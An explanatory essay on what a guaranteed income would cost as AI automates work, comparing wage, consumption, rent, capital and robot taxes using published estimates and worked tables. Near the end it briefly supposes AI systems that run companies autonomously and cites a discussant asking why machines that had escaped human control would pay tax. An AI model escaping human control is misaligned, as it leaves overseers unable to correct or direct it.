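A bill in Congress would create a trial large enough to detect moderate effects. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported that Bonnie Watson Coleman, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, proposed paying 10,000 Americans for three years and comparing them with 10,000 others. The monthly payment could equal the rent of a two-bedroom home in the recipient's area. If Congress passed the bill, it could reserve a quarter of the places in each group for people who had lost jobs in occupations exposed to automation, or 2,500 recipients and 2,500 controls.

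## What a guaranteed income would cost and who would pay

The trials left out the large taxes needed to pay for a national scheme. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone in the United States $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest on its debt.

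### Gross and net cost

The $5 trillion is the gross cost, the sum of all the payments. Many households would return some or all of their payment in extra tax. The net cost is only the money that moves from one household to another.

In 2024 American employees and self-employed people earned about $17 trillion, including benefits such as health insurance. A new 30% tax on all of it, on top of existing taxes, would raise the $5.1 trillion needed to pay 340 million people $15,000 each.

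| Household's earnings | Payments | New tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | Gains $24,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | No change |
| $180,000 | $30,000 | $54,000 | Loses $24,000 |

The gross cost for these households is $90,000 and the net cost is $24,000. The middle household gets $30,000 and pays it all back, so its payment adds to the gross cost without making anyone richer or poorer.

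Widerquist (2017), in *The Cost of Basic Income*, estimated the cost of paying $12,000 to each adult and $6,000 to each child, with people losing 50 cents of every dollar they earned. The estimated gross cost was about $3.4 trillion and the net cost $539 billion, or 2.95% of GDP. By the same estimate, the average household that gained had about two people, earned $27,000 and came out nearly $9,000 ahead.

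He considers the gross cost nearly meaningless, but it matters because it helps determine tax rates. The household earning $100,000 is no better or worse off overall, but it keeps 30 cents less of each extra dollar it earns. His low estimate of the net cost depends on the 50% rate. At that rate, an adult living alone stops gaining from the scheme once she earns $24,000, so the scheme costs little partly because it takes half of what low earners make.

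The taxes needed to fund a guaranteed income would probably discourage work more than the payments would. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that giving every adult $12,000, with no tax to fund it, would cut hours of work by 1.6% to 3.3%. They assume that hours fall by 0.3% for every 1% cut in after-tax pay for an extra hour, which implies that a 30% tax would cut hours by about 9%. If the two effects together reduced earnings by 11%, the tax would have to rise to about 34% to raise the same money, and the higher rate would discourage work a little more.

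### Who loses if cash replaces other benefits

Some supporters hope to pay for a UBI by abolishing existing programmes. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that giving every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion annually, roughly 75% of all federal spending in 2017. Leaving out people over 65 would cut the cost by only a fifth.

The largest programmes are Social Security, which pays pensions, and the public health insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid. If the government kept these three and abolished the rest, including food stamps, tax credits for low-paid workers and disability benefits, it would save about a fifth of the $3 trillion. That would pay each adult about $2,400.

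Under 2017 rules, a single mother of two who earned $18,000 could get more than $5,500 from the tax credit for low-paid workers and $2,000 from the child tax credit. If a guaranteed income of $2,400 a year replaced these benefits, she would lose over $5,000 a year, plus any food stamps. Most adults under 62 with no children, disability or earnings received less than $250 a year in benefits, so they would gain more than $2,000.

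Even the full $12,000 would leave some people worse off if it replaced their existing benefits. The average disability insurance benefit was $12,756 a year. The average household with a member over 65 received $17,400 from Social Security, plus health cover worth $12,900. Replacing both with a UBI would cut older people's support by more than a third on average.

These losses occur because existing programmes give most of their money to people who are old, disabled or raising children. To leave none of them worse off, a UBI would have to be paid on top of most existing benefits, so new taxes would have to cover nearly all of its gross cost.

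### Four futures for the federal budget

Faster growth from AI might pay for some of this. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much by adjusting forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget. The CBO forecasts that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In Dynan and colleagues' first three scenarios, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than the CBO expects. In the fourth, it grows a full point faster.

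| Scenario | Number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Output after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | Unchanged | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Inequality rises | Unchanged | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 2% fewer | The richest fifth | +16% | About 126% |
| 4. Capital takes the gains | 6% fewer | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

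Debt ends up higher than it is today in every scenario, so the government would have to raise taxes, borrow more or cut other spending to fund a guaranteed income.

Even these improvements may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions fall behind wages, for example, because the government raises them only in line with prices once people retire. Politicians have usually kept taxes and most kinds of spending roughly steady as a share of GDP. If that continued, much of the saving would disappear.

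AI adds about twice as much to output in the fourth scenario as in the second, but the effect on debt is the same because the government taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15%, which they reach in several steps:

- An investment that only just pays its way bears tax of about 6% if it is equipment and 21% if it is a building, or roughly 10% on average.
- Profits from existing assets, and profits above the normal return, bear corporate tax of 21%. Their owners then pay about 9% on capital gains, because they can delay selling and their heirs escape tax on earlier gains. Together these come to 28%.
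- Half of the new income is of each kind, which gives an average of 19%.
- Tax evasion reduces this to 15%.

If the government taxed the owners' extra income at 25.9%, the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth, debt would end at 81% of GDP instead of 126%.

### What tax on the owners would pay for it

In the fourth scenario, the owners' extra income is the natural place to look for the money. The following calculation asks what tax rate on that income alone would pay everyone $15,000. It rests on these assumptions:

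- GDP is $33 trillion today and would grow by 1.6% a year after inflation without the extra boost from AI.
- The population stays at 340 million.
- AI makes output 9% higher than it would otherwise be after 10 years, 21% higher after 20 and 35% higher after 30, as Dynan and colleagues suppose.
- All the extra output is taxable income for capital owners.
- Existing benefits continue, and nobody else pays more tax.
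- The tax does not reduce output.
- The 15% that owners would pay anyway goes to other purposes, so the new tax comes on top of it.

After 30 years, output would be $53.1 trillion without the boost and $71.7 trillion with it, both in today's dollars. The extra income would therefore be $18.6 trillion.

| Years from now | Extra capital income | New tax rate if the payment stays at $15,000 after inflation | New tax rate if it grows with output per person |
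|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.5 trillion | 147% | 187% |
| 20 | $9.5 trillion | 54% | 89% |
| 30 | $18.6 trillion | 27% | 60% |

For roughly the first 13 years, even a 100% tax on the extra income from AI would not raise enough. Payments to someone who loses her job to AI in 2030 would have to come from other taxes or from borrowing.

By the thirtieth year, adding the existing 15% brings the total rate to 42% for a fixed payment and 75% for one that grows with output per person. The fixed payment needs a lower rate, but its value falls relative to what others have. A payment of $15,000 is now about 15% of output per person, and after 30 years it would be 7%. A payment that kept pace would by then be about $32,600.

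The least realistic assumption is that the tax does not reduce output. If the tax discouraged enough investment to cut the extra output by a quarter, the new rates in the thirtieth year would be 37% and 74%. If instead a sixth of the extra output went to replacing worn-out machines, the rates would be 33% and 72%. AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete faster than most equipment.

Closing loopholes would not be enough to raise the average tax rate on the owners' extra income to 42%. If the half that comes from new investments earning just enough to be worth making were still taxed at 10%, the other half would have to be taxed at 74%, even with no evasion. An average of 75% would require a 140% rate on the other half, so the state would have to tax ordinary investment heavily too.

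The cost could instead fall on more people. Widerquist's scheme pays less and takes back half of what people earn. If a scheme like his kept its net cost at 2.95% of GDP, a new 11% tax on the extra capital income would cover it after 30 years. But his estimate uses the incomes of the 2010s. If wages stood still while output grew by a third, more households would qualify for help and the net cost would be higher.

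Dynan and colleagues list several ways to tax owners more, including a proposal from the law professor Zachary Liscow to return the top income tax rate to its level before 2017, raise the corporate rate and end the rule that lets heirs escape tax on earlier gains. Liscow estimates that taxes already apply to about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman favour taxing wealth directly. In May 2026 they backed a proposed Californian tax of 5% of billionaires' wealth, payable over five years. They drew on an estimate that billionaires there paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2% of their wealth each year.

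### Why a tax on wages would stop working

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Their technical paper works out what should replace that revenue. In its model, people differ in how much they can earn and how much wealth they start with, and the state pays everyone the same amount out of taxes, so it is also a model of how to fund a basic income.

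Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, first ask how much a tax on wages could ever raise. If capital's share of income is α (alpha), then

most that a wage tax can raise ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Epsilon (ε) measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. The table uses a value of 0.5, which means a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%.

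| Capital's share of income | Wage tax rate that raises most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 1% |

American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of GDP in tax, and the $15,000 payment would cost another 15%. Once capital's share of income reached 90%, even a 100% tax on wages could not replace current tax revenue or fund the payment.

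A tax on wages cannot raise more than total wages. If output grew fast enough, labour's smaller share could still be worth more dollars than today, and a wage tax could continue to fund a payment fixed in real terms, but not one that kept up with output.

### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. They prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. If the consumption tax rate is *t*, then

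equivalent rate on wages and existing wealth = *t* ÷ (1 + *t*)

A 25% consumption tax reduces what people can buy by as much as taking 20% of their wages or wealth would. A worker who earns $100 can buy $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, and an investor with $1,000 can buy $800 of goods and pays $200 in tax.

The consumption tax does not discourage saving. If the investor waits until his $1,000 has doubled, he can buy $1,600 of goods instead of $800, so his purchasing power still doubles. If the state instead took 20% of his investment income, he would end up with $1,800, and he would gain less by waiting. This is why they prefer taxing consumption to taxing the normal return on capital, which is the return just high enough to persuade someone to invest.

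The one-time tax on existing wealth raises money from people who became rich before the tax began, but it also falls on a retired teacher who already paid income tax on the wages she saved.

People who live on the payment would pay the consumption tax too. American households spend about two-thirds of GDP, or $22 trillion, so a 23% tax on all of it would raise $5.1 trillion. After that tax, $15,000 would buy about $12,200 of goods at today's prices. To buy as much as $15,000 does now, the payment would have to rise to about $19,500 and the tax to 30%. Taxing the difference between each person's income and savings at rising rates would protect poorer people better, but officials would need to know how much everyone saves as well as how much they earn.

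In the model, if nobody earned wages, the state could make everyone's consumption almost equal by raising the consumption tax without limit and paying out the money in equal shares. Real governments could not raise the tax nearly that much, because people would buy goods on the black market or do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if the state can raise consumption taxes only so far, it should also tax the normal return on capital, even though this would reduce investment.

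### Taxing rents

The state can also tax economic rents without putting investors off, because they would have invested for less. Land is the classic case. A landlord who collects $10,000 a year for a bare plot will still let it if the state takes half, because $5,000 is better than nothing and nobody has to be paid to produce the land. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, unique collections of data and monopoly profits as sources of rent.

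Rents are hard to tell apart from the rewards for taking a risk. One solution is to let a firm deduct the whole cost of an investment at once and then tax everything the investment brings in. At a 50% rate, the state in effect pays half the costs and takes half the proceeds. If a firm spends $100 on a project, it saves $50 in tax at the start, so it puts in only $50 of its own money. If the project returns $110, the firm keeps $55, a 10% return on its $50, the same as without the tax. If the project returns $300, the state collects $150.

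This works only if the state also shares the losses. A large firm can deduct the losses from a failed project from its other profits, but a start-up with no profits would need a payment from the tax office. Without that payment, the tax would discourage the risky projects that AI companies often undertake.

If officials cannot separate rents from normal returns, the best tax on capital is higher than it would be without rents, because the part that falls on rents does not reduce output. In the fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the extra income comes from existing assets or above-normal returns. The larger the share of that income that is rent, the less a high tax would reduce output.

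### Robots and computing power

Several proposals would tax robots, AI chips or the text that AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood divide these taxes by who uses the product. A tax on a household's robot cleaner or chatbot is an ordinary consumption tax, but a tax on a factory's robot raises the cost of everything the factory makes and leads it to use less efficient methods. In their shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now with taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

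They make an exception for cases where the state finds it hard to compensate people who lose out in other ways. A robot tax might then be worth some lost output, because it could push inventors towards tools that help workers. But the benefit shrinks as labour loses its value, because there is less wage income to protect.

They think taxes on computers and robots would become more useful later, when AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest nearly everything. Little of what those companies produce would reach people as wages or spending, so the state would have to tax the machines' capital. The state would face the same choice as the owner of a growing forest, who can cut more timber now or leave more trees to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax takes about 4% of the AI's resources each year, because the usual assumption is that people value next year's consumption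 about 4% less than this year's. In a version where the AI's resources grow by 20% a year and people care more about steady consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why machines that had escaped human control would agree to pay. If people were still in control, he thinks taxing capital would be easier than the model implies, partly because most countries already do it. He adds that heavier taxes on the owners of AI could make voters see the whole system as more legitimate. He also doubts that a large UBI would help societies through the change, and suggests using consumption taxes to pay people for currently unpaid work that they find meaningful.

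His point about control is persuasive, and it means the 4% figure has little practical use. The advice for the earlier stage is more useful, though Korinek has an interest to declare. He is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a company that would pay less under his proposals than under a tax on computing power. The shorter article discloses this role and says that Anthropic had no input. The argument against taxing firms' equipment is also much older than AI.

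### If people without jobs spend less

A consumption tax may seem to have the same weakness as a wage tax, because people who lose their jobs spend less, and the tax then raises less when more people need help. The guaranteed income would have to shrink, people would spend less again, and revenue would keep falling.

Whether this happens depends mostly on how much the owners spend. Suppose total output today is 100 and workers spend 90% of their income. In one case owners spend 40% of theirs, and in the other they spend 10%.

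| | Wages | Owners' income | Spending if owners spend 40% | Spending if owners spend 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 70 | 58 |
| Fourth scenario: output 135 | 60 | 75 | 84 | 62 |
| Most jobs gone: output 135 | 13.5 | 121.5 | 61 | 24 |

In the fourth scenario, spending rises even though all the gains go to owners. When most jobs are gone, spending falls, but only by an eighth if owners spend 40% of their income. People without jobs would spend nearly all of the revenue paid out to them, so the tax base would not shrink much further and the spiral would stop almost immediately.

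A payment that kept pace with output would need a consumption tax of 22% today and 25% in the fourth scenario. With most jobs gone, the rate would have to be 34% if owners spent 40% of their income and 86% if they spent 10%. So the objection is wrong about spending by the jobless, but it holds if owners spend very little, in which case the state would have to tax their income or wealth directly.

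Dynan and colleagues note that rich people save a much larger share of their income, and that in the fourth scenario this could leave demand too low to use everything the economy can produce. If so, output might not grow by 35%, and the tax rates calculated above would be too low.

### Effects on the whole economy

The rates above don't account for how people would respond over decades. Economists study these responses with general-equilibrium models, in which wages, interest rates, saving and work adjust to a new policy. Dynan and colleagues report that economists using such models have reached a range of conclusions about a UBI.

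In a 2024 model by the economist André Luduvice, a payment of $1,000 a month funded by a consumption tax reduces work and output but makes people better off on average. If a universal basic income (UBI) instead replaces existing benefits at no extra cost, people save more to protect themselves and output rises, but average welfare falls. Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández (2024) found that a UBI funded by taxes on earnings helped many older adults without degrees but harmed younger and future generations, mainly because higher taxes gave families less reason to invest in their children's skills.

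Both results depend on people still having worthwhile work to do. If machines had made most skills worth little, a tax that discouraged people from learning them would do much less damage. The models are therefore more useful for assessing a UBI introduced today than one introduced in the automated future its supporters fear.

### Capital that moves and firms that defy definition

An AI company can hold its patents in a low-tax country and have its American business pay royalties there, which shifts profits out of the United States without moving any engineers. Dynan and colleagues warn that a country that raises capital taxes on its own will collect less revenue and lose more growth than it would if other countries raised theirs too. A consumption tax is harder to avoid because it depends on where the customer lives.

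More than 130 countries have agreed in principle on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues doubt that countries will enforce it well, and think tension between the big technology powers makes lasting tax agreements hard to reach. The 42% rate calculated above is nearly three times the minimum, so countries could still undercut one another by a wide margin under the agreement.

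A tax on AI companies alone would also need a definition of an AI company. Suppose a bank uses its own software to replace 5,000 clerks, while a start-up sells a chatbot at a loss. Only the bank makes a profit, but it might not count as an AI company. Dynan and colleagues call the problem daunting and say the alternative might be to calculate how much of every firm's profit comes from AI. A tax on all capital income, or on all rents, would not need a definition of an AI company.

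A tax on chatbot use has a similar problem. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, but a freelance translator may use the same subscription to translate a contract and plan a holiday.

### Countries without AI companies

Some countries may lose jobs while the profits go to companies elsewhere. If a Portuguese call centre closes because its clients have switched to American software, the state loses the staff's income tax and pays their benefits. It could tax AI services that households buy, but the call centre's clients are businesses, whose purchases Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. Portugal gains only if the clients are Portuguese and their savings lead to lower prices, higher pay or taxable profits.

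The same payment is also a much heavier burden in a poorer country. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues simulated paying $1,000 a month to all, half or a tenth of the workforce in each country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the strain was worst for the poorer members. In a country with output of $20,000 a person and half the population in the workforce, paying every worker would cost 30% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States. A poorer country would probably choose a smaller payment, since its prices are lower. But smaller countries also tend to pay more to borrow, and companies can leave them more easily.

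Supporting only the unemployed would be far cheaper. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues calculate that if AI raised Australian unemployment by 12.5 percentage points, about a quarter of a percentage point of extra economic growth a year would cover the added spending. They assume that tax revenue rises as fast as output, which is doubtful if the extra output goes to lightly taxed owners, and even more doubtful if they live abroad.
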